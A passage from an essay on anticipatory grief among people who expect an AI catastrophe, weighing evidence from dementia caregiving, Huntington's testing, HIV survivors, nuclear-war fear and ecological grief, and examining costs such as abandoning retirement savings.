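The findings on friends and self-blame probably apply to people in AI safety, because neither depends on there being a patient. The finding on information is less likely to apply. Caregivers who learned about dementia felt less frustrated, but dementia follows a broadly familiar course, while AI forecasts change every few months and often conflict. Farida's forty checks a day haven't made her any calmer. Tackling practical problems may also help less when the problem is far too large for one person, though a researcher can still finish a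 safety test or agree with her husband not to discuss timelines after dinner.

### What treatment achieves

Therapists have tried to reduce grief before a death, with uncertain results. *Effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for anticipatory grief in informal caregivers* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11 studies of psychological and social support for people caring for someone with dementia.

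Across six studies, grief within a month was 0.57 standard deviations lower with treatment, which would be a moderate effect. But the plausible range ran from a reduction of 1.14 to an increase of 0.01, so the result just missed statistical significance. Between one and six months, the average effect across three studies was larger, at 0.76, but the range was wide enough to include both a very large benefit and some harm. The improvement was clear only after six months or more, and that result came from two studies. Depression also fell in the short term.

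Fu and colleagues rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty. The early averages favoured treatment, but the studies were too few, and their short-term and medium-term results too varied, to establish whether it works. No type of therapy stood out, though they think individual cognitive behavioural therapy by phone or online may help in the long run.

Other trials are no more helpful. Patinadan and colleagues found ten good randomised trials that might bear on anticipatory grief in patients or families, but none addressed such grief directly, and eight treated only patients. In one trial that included relatives, a therapist helped families talk openly and handle conflict while the patient was alive. These families were less distressed 13 months later, but the most hostile ones didn't benefit.

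Patinadan and colleagues compared the ten treatments with a 1976 list of tasks for families. One task was to believe that one can and will exist in a future without the patient, which would make no sense to someone who expects to die with everyone else. Other tasks would still make sense, such as expressing one's feelings and staying involved with the people one is afraid of losing.

Bonanno and colleagues thought that therapy was unlikely to help people who were already coping well, and could harm them by undermining the ways they were coping. An AI safety organisation would therefore do better to make a therapist available than to send the whole staff on a grief course. For someone like Colin, who is probably depressed, treating the depression should come first, since the Danish study found it a stronger warning sign than grief and its treatments are better tested.

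### How to study grief in AI safety

The Danish results would matter more to people in AI safety if a catastrophe left survivors. If AI took control without killing everyone, or killed some people well before others, those who had grieved most beforehand might well struggle most afterwards. If it killed everyone at once, only the findings about life before the loss would apply, and caregiving distorts those findings most. The 15% rate of severe grief among the Danish caregivers doesn't apply in either case, because they knew that someone close to them was dying.

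A better study would start early, as Bonanno and colleagues did. Researchers could recruit 1,200 students at the beginning of graduate work in computer science, before most of them had thought much about AI risk, and record their moods, past depression and hopes for the future. Some would come to expect a catastrophe and others wouldn't, so researchers could compare the two groups.

Every three months, the students would report their P(doom), any plans they had dropped, their workload and how secure their jobs were. They would complete separate questionnaires on depression, anxiety, preparedness and grief over future losses. Researchers would first have to write the grief questionnaire. To measure functioning, they could use wrist monitors for sleep, records of sick leave, and ratings from a colleague and a partner who hadn't seen the questionnaires. They could also ask about big decisions,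 such as leaving a job, and ask a year later whether the students regretted them.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether their grief rose before their functioning declined. If a woman's grief rose in March and her sleep got worse in June, while her workload and depression stayed the same, there would be better reason to think grief was the cause than a single survey could give. Sudden news, such as the November 2026 forecast, would also help because it can change many people's expectations in the same week. Researchers would have to keep following people who left the field, or the results would miss those worst affected.

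Even this couldn't prove that grief impairs anyone, since something unmeasured might cause both the grief and the impairment. A trial would give stronger evidence. The researchers could randomly assign half of the severely grieving participants to start therapy at once and the rest to start six months later, then see whether those whose grief eased first also slept and worked better. But even if 15% of the 1,200 were severely grieving, each group would have only 90 people, and the trial would probably miss an effect as small as the one CALM had on depression in cancer patients.

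## Uncertain prognoses and losses that do not come

The caregivers in the Danish study knew that someone close to them was dying, but Ruth, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within fifteen years at 60%, doesn't know whether her son will reach thirty. She could grieve for his adulthood for years and then watch him grow up. Nobody has studied this in people who fear AI, but researchers have studied the families of missing people, people at risk of an inherited fatal disease, and people with HIV who prepared to die and then lived.

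### Ambiguous loss

Pauline Boss, an American family therapist, introduced the idea of ambiguous loss in the 1970s. *Animal ethical mourning*, a study of grief over animals, summarises the two forms she described. In one, a person is physically absent but psychologically present, like a soldier missing in action whose wife still expects him to return. In the other, the person is physically present but psychologically absent, like a mother with severe dementia.

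After a death, people usually have a body, a certificate and a funeral, which make the death hard to doubt. The family of a missing soldier has none of these. In *Families of the missing*, Boss (2018) writes that such families usually resist change and keep hoping for the person's return. The soldier's wife may feel that she has abandoned him if she gives his clothes away, but keeping them for thirty years puts her own life on hold. Families may still have no answer years later. When Boss was writing, almost half of the people missing after the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center were still missing.

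Boss thinks the ambiguity causes the suffering and lies outside the family, so therapists should help people live well without an answer. She recommends "both-and" thinking, in which the wife tells herself that her husband is probably dead and that he may also come back. Boss's granddaughter, who studies physics, compared this to Schrödinger's cat, which is both alive and dead until someone opens the box. Boss answered that these families often never find out.

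In *Agony and uncertainty*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which supports the families of missing people in many countries, calls her theory a watershed for its work. This shows that aid workers find the theory useful, but not how much it helps the families.

### Does an expected catastrophe fit?

Neither form fits Ruth well. Her son is at home and is his usual self, but he may never reach adulthood. *Animal ethical mourning* stretches the second form to cover a forest that is still standing but has lost much of its wildlife, and so part of what made it that forest. The form could be stretched in the same way to cover a boy who is present but whose future is gone, although nobody can check that loss the way an ecologist can count the species a forest has lost.

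Boss also uses the term more broadly. In *Ambiguous Loss* (Harvard ALI Social Impact Review), she includes the loss of "trust in the world as a safe and predictable place" during the Covid pandemic, along with cancelled graduations and weddings. The introduction to an NPR interview with her (2022) extends the idea to climate change. Many people who expect an AI catastrophe have lost the same kind of trust, so the broader meaning fits them, but it also fits so many other people that we can predict little about any of them from it.

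A missing soldier is already either alive or dead, and nothing his wife does will change that, whereas people may still prevent an AI catastrophe. Boss advises people with ambiguous losses to cope by taking action, such as working for a cause. This advice may suit Ruth better than the soldier's wife, because Ruth's work might affect the outcome. The advice can also make it harder for her to stop working.

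A missing soldier can end his family's uncertainty by coming home, but Ruth can't expect anything so clear. A catastrophe would settle the question, but no government could announce on a particular day that AI will never kill everyone. If things go well, she may only notice at sixty that she hasn't worried about it for years.

### Testing for Huntington's disease

People at risk of Huntington's disease are in a position closer to that of someone with a high P(doom). The disease destroys nerve cells in the brain, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene. Anyone who inherits it will develop the disease unless something else kills them first. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50 and get worse over 10 to 25 years until death, and there is no cure. A healthy 25-year-old woman whose father has Huntington's therefore has an even chance of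 developing a fatal illness and only a rough idea of when it would start.

Unlike Ruth, she can take a test. Before researchers isolated the gene in 1993, laboratories had to trace nearby stretches of DNA through a family. The result could raise or lower someone's estimated risk, but sometimes left it unchanged. Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington’s Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme, all of whom had counselling before and after. Participants answered questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being before the test, then 7 to 10 days, 6 months and 12 months after the results.

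| Result | People | Compared with before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 58 | Less distress at every follow-up |
| Higher risk | 37 | No significant change at any single follow-up, but distress and depression fell slightly over the year |
| No change in risk | 40 | Lower well-being at every follow-up |

After a year, the people who still had no answer were more depressed and had lower well-being than those who had received either good or bad news, even though they were less likely to have the gene than the people with bad news.

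The groups were small, and at least one of these differences only just reached statistical significance. Disappointment may also be a simpler explanation than uncertainty, since people had entered the programme hoping to find out and some left without an answer. And a year is a short time in a disease that may not start for another twenty. The people with bad news could still go to work and play with their children, and their scores might be different once symptoms began.

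Other research gives partial support. Müller and Kreuz, in *Coping strategies of persons at risk for Huntington’s disease*, compared healthy people who knew they carried the gene with people at risk who hadn't taken the test. They had expected the two groups to cope differently, but the groups coped in similar ways, and the carriers were in a slightly better mood. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington’s disease* attributes the anxiety and depression common among people at risk partly to uncertainty about whether they have the gene and partly to the anticipation of symptoms. A bad result would make that anticipation worse.

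Müller and Kreuz warn that people choose whether to take the test. Those who do may be the ones who find uncertainty hardest to bear, or who think they can cope with bad news. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), only 10 to 15% of people who know they are at risk have taken the test. Researchers had expected many more to want it, if only to end the uncertainty. In a study that drew on 733 people who had decided against testing, the two main reasons were that no effective treatment existed and that they could never unlearn the result.

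Most people at risk of Huntington's therefore seem to prefer a 50% risk to a definite answer. That needn't conflict with the Canadian results, because a person can dread an answer and still adapt to it once it comes. But it means we can't assume that people who avoid the test would feel better if they took it.

The father who puts the chance of a good outcome at 3% or 5% is more like those who take the test. He finds uncertainty harder than being sure that everyone is doomed, and feels tempted to raise his P(doom) just to feel certain. He also suspects that bad news might hurt less if he had no hope left. He tries to resist the temptation because he wants his beliefs to be accurate.

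The Canadian results make his temptation to round up easier to understand, but they don't show that rounding up would help. The people with bad news had learned something true about their own DNA, and a counsellor had helped them prepare for it. Someone who rounds 60% up to 95% because it feels more settled has no new information, and the next hopeful development may unsettle her again. She may also start making decisions that only make sense at 95%.

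Good news can be hard as well. Müller and Kreuz report that a significant number of people who learned that they didn't have the gene had severe difficulty coping with their new status. A man who always assumed he would be ill by 40 may have avoided marriage or never pursued a career. If he learns at 38 that he will probably live to be old, he has made no plans for it.

### The soldier's wife

The best-known story about grieving for someone who then survives comes from Lindemann's 1944 paper. A soldier came back from the front and complained that his wife no longer loved him. Lindemann attributed this to her having expected him to die and done her grief work so thoroughly that she had freed herself from him.

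If this can happen, it is frightening for parents who expect an AI catastrophe. Ruth might protect herself by loving her son a little less, and then find in 2042 that he has grown up and she hardly knows him.

But the story is very weak evidence. It concerns one couple and begins with the husband's complaint, and nobody had measured how much his wife loved him before he left. She might have married him in a hurry, met someone else, or found that the war had changed him. Many wartime marriages failed, and Lindemann didn't compare wives who had grieved with wives who hadn't. His explanation also doesn't fit caregivers, since those who grieve most before a death tend to grieve more after it, which suggests that they haven't detached themselves.

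Ruth also sees her son every day and he asks her for help with his homework, whereas the soldier's wife had to keep loving a man who was thousands of miles away and might already be dead. If Ruth does withdraw from her son, she or her husband may notice in time to do something about it.

### Preparing to die of HIV

Better evidence comes from the mid-1990s, when protease inhibitors and other new drugs began to save people who were dying of AIDS. Many had accepted that they would die. Doctors and journalists called their recovery the Lazarus syndrome, after the man Jesus raises from the dead in the Bible.

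Brashers, Neidig and colleagues (1999), in *'In an important way, I did die'*, interviewed people with HIV or AIDS in six focus groups. Participants described getting better as an unexpected new source of stress. They had to reconsider what to hope for, who they were, how to get on with the people around them and what a good life would be. For example, a man whose friends had been looking after him might have to become an ordinary friend again and think about a job. Participants also didn't know how long the drugs would keep working, so they couldn't simply go from expecting death to expecting a long life.

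*Lazarus Phenomena in Gay Men Living with HIV* (Thompson, 2003) used material collected in Dublin and in Providence, Rhode Island, in 1999. The men's reactions varied. Thompson concluded that long-term survival required an exceptional tolerance for ambiguity and an ability to rebuild a future, and suggested that both may be linked to career opportunities, support from others and personal resilience. If so, a man with savings and a profession to go back to would find it easier to start again than a man who had given up both.

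In *Back to Life Back to Reality*, from POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, a 46-year-old man in Atlanta says doctors had told him so often that he was going to die that he gave away everything he owned. He ran up a credit card debt, sold two life insurance policies and visited 34 countries in a year. When the new drugs arrived he was angry, because he had finally accepted his death and planned for it. Another man told POZ that in 1996 an aeroplane was on standby to take his body to Puerto Rico, where his funeral was already arranged. He survived without the new drugs, and he too was angry when he realised he would live, because he was exhausted.

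These accounts can't show how common such difficulties were. The focus groups included only people who had once accepted that they would die, and the magazine was writing about how hard it was to come back. There was also no comparison group of survivors who had never given up hope, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from preparing for death and how much from being so ill.

They do suggest that emotional and practical preparation leave different problems behind. The man in Atlanta could get over his anger, but he still owed the money. He hadn't been foolish, since almost everything his doctors knew supported their forecast, and he had enjoyed visiting 34 countries. But he had acted as if the forecast couldn't be wrong.

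People who expect an AI catastrophe are usually much more likely to be wrong than people with HIV who expected to die. They are also healthy, so they would have less to recover from. But people with HIV knew why they had survived. If no AI catastrophe comes, people may argue for decades about whether safety research prevented it or the danger was never real. A woman who gave up having children because of AI might find it very hard to live with the possibility that the danger was never real.

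### The other 40%

Suppose Owen is 35 and thinks there is a 60% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2040. He has been putting $5,000 a year into a pension, studying for a statistics degree in the evenings and seeing friends most weekends. He now decides that none of it is worth the effort.

In the 60% of cases where he is right, he has lost little by giving up the pension. In the other 40%, he is 49 and has saved nothing for fourteen years. At 4% annual growth after inflation, the $70,000 he didn't save would have been worth about $91,000 by then and $185,000 when he turned 67. He could still catch up, but only by saving about $7,200 a year from 49 to 67 on top of what he would have saved anyway.

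Whether this is a mistake depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe. The table shows what the $70,000 would be worth to him at 67 on average, counting it as worth nothing if a catastrophe happens. It leaves out the risk of a catastrophe after 2040 and of dying early from something else.

| P(doom) by 2040 | Average value at 67 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $176,000 |
| 30% | $130,000 |
| 60% | $74,000 |
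| 95% | $9,000 |

At 60%, Owen would get back slightly more on average than he put in. The average doesn't reflect that he would miss $5,000 far more at 70, with no pension, than he does now, which is a good reason to keep saving something. At 95%, only a very strong fear of a poor old age would justify saving.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has said that he doesn't save for retirement. That is consistent for someone nearly certain of extinction. Owen would be making a mistake if he copied Soares without sharing his forecast. The mistake is easy to make where people often repeat the advice. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) lists "No point in saving for retirement" among the things people say in the online community around LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk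 takes place.

A reasonable objection to saving even at 60% is that if AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, it may make everyone so rich that Owen's pension hardly matters. But that is a second forecast, and he could be wrong about it too. The pension matters most if AI brings neither catastrophe nor enormous wealth. If he gives that outcome a 20% chance, he still has the same chance of needing the money.

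His degree is a closer decision. He would finish it in 2029, so he would probably have some years to use it whatever happens, but AI may take over the work it qualifies him for. The friendships are an easy decision because he enjoys seeing his friends now, and so gets most of the benefit even if everyone dies in 2035. If he neglects them and nobody dies, he can't go back and spend those fourteen years with them.

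Ruth has a similar problem with her son's university fund. If her 60% is spread evenly over fifteen years, the chance of a catastrophe before he turns eighteen is 40%. By her own estimate, he will probably reach university age before anything happens, but she has stopped paying into the fund because she is grieving for his adulthood.

In the discussion of Valentine's post, one reader pointed out that believing the world is about to end can also excuse people from dealing with smaller problems that they could solve but would rather not. Owen could check whether this applies to him by looking at what he has dropped. If he gave up the degree and the pension but kept an expensive skiing holiday, AI may not be his only reason for dropping them.

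### When to think again

The man in Atlanta learned that his forecast was wrong when a drug arrived. People who expect an AI catastrophe may get no such signal, so it might help to decide in advance when to reconsider. In mid-2025, Valentine proposed that if 2028 arrived and the situation still felt basically the same, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a certain level. Investors give the instruction beforehand because it is hard to be sensible at the time.

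Valentine was mainly concerned that some of the fear might come from something other than AI. Talk of doom on LessWrong reminded one of Valentine's friends of a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really a loop. Valentine suspected that many people there were expressing pain from very early childhood, and told a story about a retreat around 2015. While Valentine was explaining how humanity ignored its real problems, the man running a session said he didn't follow all of it but Valentine seemed upset, and offered a hug. Valentine cried and felt better, although nothing about the world had changed.

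Valentine acknowledged that the childhood theory is speculative. One reader saw no reason to single out trauma, even if the forecasts turned out to be distorted. But the proposal doesn't depend on the theory, because people can get stuck in a gloomy forecast for many reasons, including having friends who share it.

Another reader raised the best objection, which was about the date. The reader said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a normal 2028 would be just what those people expected. Valentine hadn't known this and had mostly heard people worry about the next few years.

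Owen's numbers show how strong the objection is. If he spreads his 60% evenly over the fourteen years to the end of 2040, getting through 2027 without a catastrophe lowers the chance of one in the remaining years only to 58%. Getting to the end of 2033 lowers it to 43%, and getting to the end of 2037 lowers it to 24%. He would learn more if AI progress also stalled, but surviving 2027 alone should give him little comfort.

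One reader pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be. Others described what would change their timelines. Valentine told one of them that this didn't answer the question, which was what people would expect to see if their distress, rather than the facts, were driving the talk of doom. Another reader suggested that one sign might be people paying more attention to timelines than good strategy calls for.

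It also seems unlikely that 2028 will feel like the middle of 2025, given how far AI has advanced since then. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines getting longer again. By November 2026 his timelines had shortened a lot, and he reported fear, sadness and anger. If he had made large changes to his life that he meant to be permanent each time his forecast moved, he would have had to reverse some of them within eighteen months.

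Setting a personal date to review the forecast would avoid the main objection. Owen could write down today what he expects AI to be able to do by the end of 2030, and which of his plans he would take up again if it can't. He should also ask a friend who doesn't share his forecast to read it with him then, since by that time he may have thought of good reasons to wait until 2035.

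## Mourning over nuclear war and climate change

In 1982, more than a third of American high-school seniors thought that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes. Like people who expect an AI catastrophe, they feared a loss that everyone would share, that experts disagreed about and that people could still prevent. Climate change is similar, except that some of its losses have already happened. Researchers have studied feelings about both threats, but the nuclear studies covered worry and despair rather than grief.

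### Teenagers and the bomb

The 1982 figure comes from Monitoring the Future, a survey given each spring to between 16,000 and 19,000 seniors at about 130 schools. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reports how the answers changed over seven years.

| Answer | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who often worried about nuclear war | 7.2% | 31.2% |
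| Boys who never worried about it | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who expected annihilation in their lifetimes | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who expected annihilation in their lifetimes | 20.2% | 36.0% |

*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a thesis about the fears of that period, describes Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's study of data from 1975 to 1984. They used "nuclear concern" for worrying often about nuclear war, and "nuclear despair" for thinking that annihilation is likely and that humanity probably won't survive. Among boys, the two rose at different rates, with frequent worry more than quadrupling while the expectation of annihilation rose by about half.

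*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that concern and despair were almost unrelated. Students who worried a lot tended to be interested in government and to believe that they could influence it. Students who despaired tended to have low self-esteem, poor mental health and little interest in politics.

"Nuclear despair" was a forecast, like a high P(doom), so even a cheerful student who thought humanity was finished would have counted as despairing. The survey can't show that this forecast caused the low self-esteem, so it doesn't establish that a high P(doom) is bad for people. A sixteen-year-old who feels worthless may expect everything to go wrong, including world politics. AI safety researchers have also usually spent years studying the danger, so their forecasts probably depend less on their general outlook than a teenager's did.

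Other studies of nuclear fear seem to contradict each other. The psychologist Michael Newcomb found that young adults with more nuclear anxiety used more drugs, had lower self-esteem and felt less supported by other people (reported in Fiske, 1986, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*). But in a 1983 survey of 913 Californian students, those who worried most about nuclear war had higher self-esteem and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. A study of 356 students in the Chicago area found no difference in coping, drug abuse or delinquency between those who raised nuclear issues and those who didn't.

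Diamond and Bachman's distinction may explain some of this. If a measure of "nuclear anxiety" mixes frequent worry with hopelessness, its links with mental health will depend on how much of each it contains. A survey of AI safety researchers with only one question about "distress over AI" would have the same problem.

In Toronto, 8% of about a thousand students felt afraid or anxious about nuclear war almost every day. These students thought more about their own futures than the others, and felt more able to influence politics. Students who said they weren't afraid at all felt the most helpless and were the least interested in planning, so some of them may have been calm because they had given up.

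Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown the nuclear threat to cause serious mental illness, but that no large study had tested whether it did. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who had interviewed children at length, doubted that most of them cared much about the threat. He thought the deeply worried ones mainly had upper-class parents in the anti-nuclear movement. The national survey is evidence against his view, since seniors who didn't plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did.

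According to Powell, fear of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and then declined. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that, over the whole decade, young people tended to decide that war wasn't imminent rather than become fatalistic. Deciding that an AI catastrophe isn't imminent would be a comfortable way to cope too, but it is hard for anyone who believes the short timelines of late 2026.

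It would be useful to know whether the despairing seniors of 1982 went on to save less or have fewer children than classmates with similar moods and backgrounds. Such a difference would be the best available evidence of what people lose by expecting a catastrophe that doesn't come.

### Adults who carried on

Most adults responded to the nuclear threat by doing nothing. Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and found that people imagined nuclear war as total destruction, did not expect to survive it, and seldom worried about it. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third, on average.

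Fiske compares them to a friend who had cancer and a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend rarely worried and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, and others thought she was denying reality. A person can likewise sincerely give a P(doom) of 33% in a survey without grieving or even being very upset.

Anti-nuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could help prevent it. In some studies they were also more worried and angrier, but less hopeless. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, said they weren't worried. They thought that nobody could prevent a nuclear war, but that they might live through it.

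Like the activists, AI safety researchers are trying to prevent a catastrophe. But for the activists, "often" meant several minutes a day, while a safety researcher may think about AI for eight hours and then read about it in bed. People with that much exposure may not stay in good spirits as the activists did. The activists' good spirits may also have depended on believing that their work could succeed, and many AI safety researchers doubt that theirs can.

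### Joanna Macy's workshops

Joanna Macy, an American activist and scholar of Buddhism, thought that people ignored the nuclear threat because they were suppressing their despair about it, afraid that it would overwhelm them or make them seem morbid. She believed that suppressing it used up energy and dulled their other feelings. From the late 1970s she ran workshops in which people told each other what they feared for the world, often in tears, and then planned what to do. She thought that expressing despair in a group helped people see that it came from caring about the world, and gave them more energy to act. She later used similar methods for grief over the environment.

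No controlled trial seems to have tested this claim. Most accounts of the workshops come from people who led or attended them, and people who spend a weekend discussing nuclear despair are probably already more willing than most to act. A fair test would randomly assign volunteers to a workshop or to a weekend of lectures on arms control, then compare what each group did over the following year.

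The television film *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear war and its aftermath, provided a rough test of part of the idea. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. According to Fiske, people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks, whether or not they had seen the film, and some felt more worried or hopeless. Their views on nuclear policy didn't change, and they didn't write to the White House in large numbers, but some contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly for information.

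Painful feelings alone therefore did not turn many people into activists. Macy could reasonably reply that viewers sat at home with nobody to help them express those feelings or decide what to do next. But the activists in Fiske's review differed from other people in believing that action works, so a workshop might succeed by giving people that belief and some allies, even if nobody expressed painful feelings.

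### Ecological grief

Researchers have studied grief over climate change more directly. In *Ecological grief as a mental health response to climate change* (2018), Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis described ecological grief as "a natural and legitimate response" to losses in nature. They drew on their research with Indigenous people in Northern Canada and farmers in the Australian Wheatbelt, who had watched the land change. In *Hope and mourning in the Anthropocene* (Discard Studies, 2018), they called this grief overlooked and expected it to affect more people.

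They proposed three kinds of ecological grief, according to the kind of loss:

- **Physical losses**, such as a species that has died out or a forest that has burned down.
- **Lost environmental knowledge**, and the identity that rested on it. A farmer may no longer be able to use what his father taught him about when the rain comes.
- **Losses still to come**, whether of places, species, livelihoods or ways of life.

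The third kind is closest to grief over an expected AI catastrophe. The second resembles what Jiao feels about slow scholarship, a skill that took people years to acquire and may soon have no use.

Comtesse, Ertl and colleagues (2021), in *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change*, doubt that people respond to expected ecological losses mainly with grief. They think that yearning is central to grief, and that people who face a future threat will mostly be anxious. On their account, ecological grief requires a loss that has already happened, though a future occasion can revive the grief. Their example is someone who learned to ski on a mountain that has since lost its snow, and who grieves because he won't be able to teach his children there.

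They would probably call Ruth anxious, but she does yearn to know her son at thirty. If giving up her plans for his future counts as a loss, then losing his thirtieth birthday is a little like the skier losing the lesson with his children. Ruth's loss depends on a forecast that may be wrong, though, while anyone can see that the mountain is bare.

### Measuring grief over the climate

When Comtesse and colleagues were writing, nobody had a proper questionnaire for ecological grief, and most of the evidence came from interviews. Researchers now have the Ecological Grief Questionnaire, in which people rate six statements from 1 to 4, for a total between 6 and 24. One statement is about being sad at no longer seeing many once-familiar plants and animals.

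In *Exploring the relationships between eco-anxiety, eco-guilt, eco-grief, and pro-environmental behavior*, Petkovski, Steinrücke and Dominguez-Rodriguez (2026) gave 311 Dutch and German adults questionnaires on anxiety, guilt and grief about the environment. People who scored higher on any of the three also did more for the environment. Grief didn't help to explain why anxious people did more, while guilt played a complicated part.

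This is modest evidence that ecological grief and action go together. The participants answered only once, so the study can't show which came first, and many of them came from the researchers' own networks. The actions included buying more organic fruit and vegetables, which takes far less commitment than spending a career on preventing a disaster. The study also provides little evidence about whether grief impairs people, because it excluded anyone who was in treatment for a psychological disorder or had recently had suicidal thoughts.

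There is much more research on anxiety about the environment. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies, mostly of people aged 18 to 29. Eco-anxiety had an average correlation of 0.29 with depression, 0.34 with general anxiety and 0.30 with stress. Eco-anxiety and depression therefore share only about 8% of their variation, which suggests that most of what eco-anxiety scales measure isn't depression. There were too few studies to do the same analysis for other feelings, and the search terms didn't include "grief".

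Even the anxiety scales measure more than anxiety. *Assessing eco-anxiety across the lifespan* points out that the Eco-Anxiety Questionnaire includes a statement about being angry at people who do nothing for the environment. Questionnaires also need to separate feeling bad from functioning badly. *Introduction and behavioral validation of the climate change distress and impairment scale* presents a questionnaire that covers both. A similar one for AI would be valuable, because a researcher can be miserable about the future and still do excellent work.

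### Health risk or useful response?

Comtesse and colleagues think that ecological grief could harm some people's health and also lead people to protect the environment. They describe three ways it might do harm. It could hinder recovery from a traumatic event such as a wildfire. Grieving people who withdraw from friends and hobbies could lose the support that protects them from mental illness. And grief could add to other strains, such as poverty or physical illness.

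There is some evidence that ecological grief is harmful. *Clinical Ecopsychology* links it and related distress to a greater perceived risk of depression and suicide, and notes that people who live close to nature are more vulnerable. *Ecological grief in the Fernald Community Cohort*, a pilot study, cites earlier research that linked such grief to anxiety, sleep disorders and drug or alcohol abuse. But a farmer whose land has dried out has also lost income and perhaps his home, and either loss could make him depressed even if he didn't grieve for the landscape. AI safety researchers rarely have such losses, so their risk is probably lower than these findings suggest.

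By contrast, Comtesse and colleagues cite research in which people who were somewhat distressed about the environment coped with their distress and went on to act. They expect most people with ecological grief to function well, but say that it could also make some feel that nothing they do matters. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* warns that activism itself may bring burnout and hostility. It adds that researchers still don't know whether distress leads to action, action leads to distress, or both.

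Whether grief is a risk and whether it is a useful response are two questions, because grief that helps the world may harm the person who feels it. A woman might campaign tirelessly to protect the Great Barrier Reef because she is heartbroken about it, and ruin her sleep and marriage in the process. The same could happen to an AI safety researcher whose grief keeps her at her desk until midnight.

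### Scientists who study the damage

Climate scientists are the closest professional match for AI safety researchers, since both study a danger that threatens their own families. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024) describes a survey of 92 scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Of these, 61% had felt anxiety, grief or distress because of climate change, and 21% felt it often. Climate change had influenced 41% of them in choosing where to live and 17% in their decisions about having children.

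These figures may be too high for climate scientists in general if the most upset were the most likely to respond. They also don't show how many were grieving, because respondents who felt only anxiety were counted too. But they do show that expecting a disaster can affect the plans as well as the moods of people who study it. It would be easy to ask AI safety researchers the same questions.

Head and Harada (2017), in *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain*, studied how a group of Australian climate scientists managed their emotions. The scientists stressed how dispassionate they were, suppressed painful feelings, joked, and switched off from work. They did this partly to meet the norms of science, partly because climate deniers were attacking them, and partly to protect themselves and their families. One said they would be in poor shape if they thought about climate change all the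 time.

Suppressing these feelings helped the scientists keep working. This fits the dual process model, which treats time away from a loss as part of coping, better than it fits Macy's theory, in which suppression drains people. Head and Harada still concluded that scientists need to acknowledge and discuss painful emotions. Their interviews can't show whether that would help, partly because anyone who found the work unbearable may already have left.

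Two years later, three British marine and behavioural biologists took a stronger position in a letter to *Science*, *Grieving environmental scientists need support*. Gordon, Radford and Simpson (2019) argued that suppressing grief carries profound risks because emotional trauma can damage imagination and clear thinking. They wanted universities to learn from medicine, disaster relief, the police and the armed forces by offering training, debriefing after disturbing events, support from colleagues and managers, and counselling. They also called the idea that scientists must be "dispassionate observers" a dangerous illusion. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists must be allowed cry about environmental crisis*, Radford added that unaddressed grief can "cloud judgment" and make people feel there is no way forward.

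The letter cites Head and Harada's study as evidence that environmental scientists suppress their feelings, but doesn't mention that suppressing them helped the scientists persevere. Its proposals seem sensible for people who want help, though the comparison with the police is imperfect. A police officer can talk through a particular shooting the next day, whereas a biologist may watch a reef die over ten years. An AI safety researcher may have no disturbing event to discuss, unless a model does something alarming in a test.

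*When climate scientists cry* (spiked, 2019) objected that the letter encouraged people to respond to climate change mainly with emotion. Other climate scientists have since defended their feelings in public. One of them, quoted in Islands Business' *‘We have emotions too’*, asks where scientists would find the drive to do better if they didn't acknowledge their emotions. AI safety researchers face a similar difficulty. Critics already accuse the field of exaggerating, and a researcher who cries in an interview may make that accusation easier to believe.

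### What carries over to AI safety

The evidence on frequent worry probably applies best to AI. In several nuclear surveys, people who worried a lot did no worse than others if they thought they could help, and those who had given up did worse. AI safety researchers are also likely to cope better if they can believe in their work. The findings on climate scientists' habits, such as joking and switching off, should apply too, because they concern how people handle any frightening subject at work.

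Grief over visible damage is much less like grief over an expected AI catastrophe. In August 2019, Iceland held a funeral for Okjökull, the first of its glaciers lost to climate change, and unveiled a plaque addressed to the future. *Beyond crisis and grief* reports that the funeral inspired similar ceremonies around the world. The mourners at Okjökull could gather where the ice had been, but people who expect an AI catastrophe have no such place to go.

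Public recognition helps climate scientists only up to a point. The 2024 review cites polls in which 67% of people in Britain and 58% in the United States were alarmed or concerned about climate change, but only 55% and 40% thought humans were its main cause. Relatives may therefore dismiss a climate scientist's grief too, which is one reason some researchers still call ecological grief disenfranchised. The two fields differ more in how far experts agree. A climate scientist who doubts herself can rely on her colleagues' near-unanimous agreement that humans are warming the planet. An AI safety researcher with a P(doom) of 60% knows that most AI researchers give a far lower figure, so she has to wonder whether her grief rests on a mistake.

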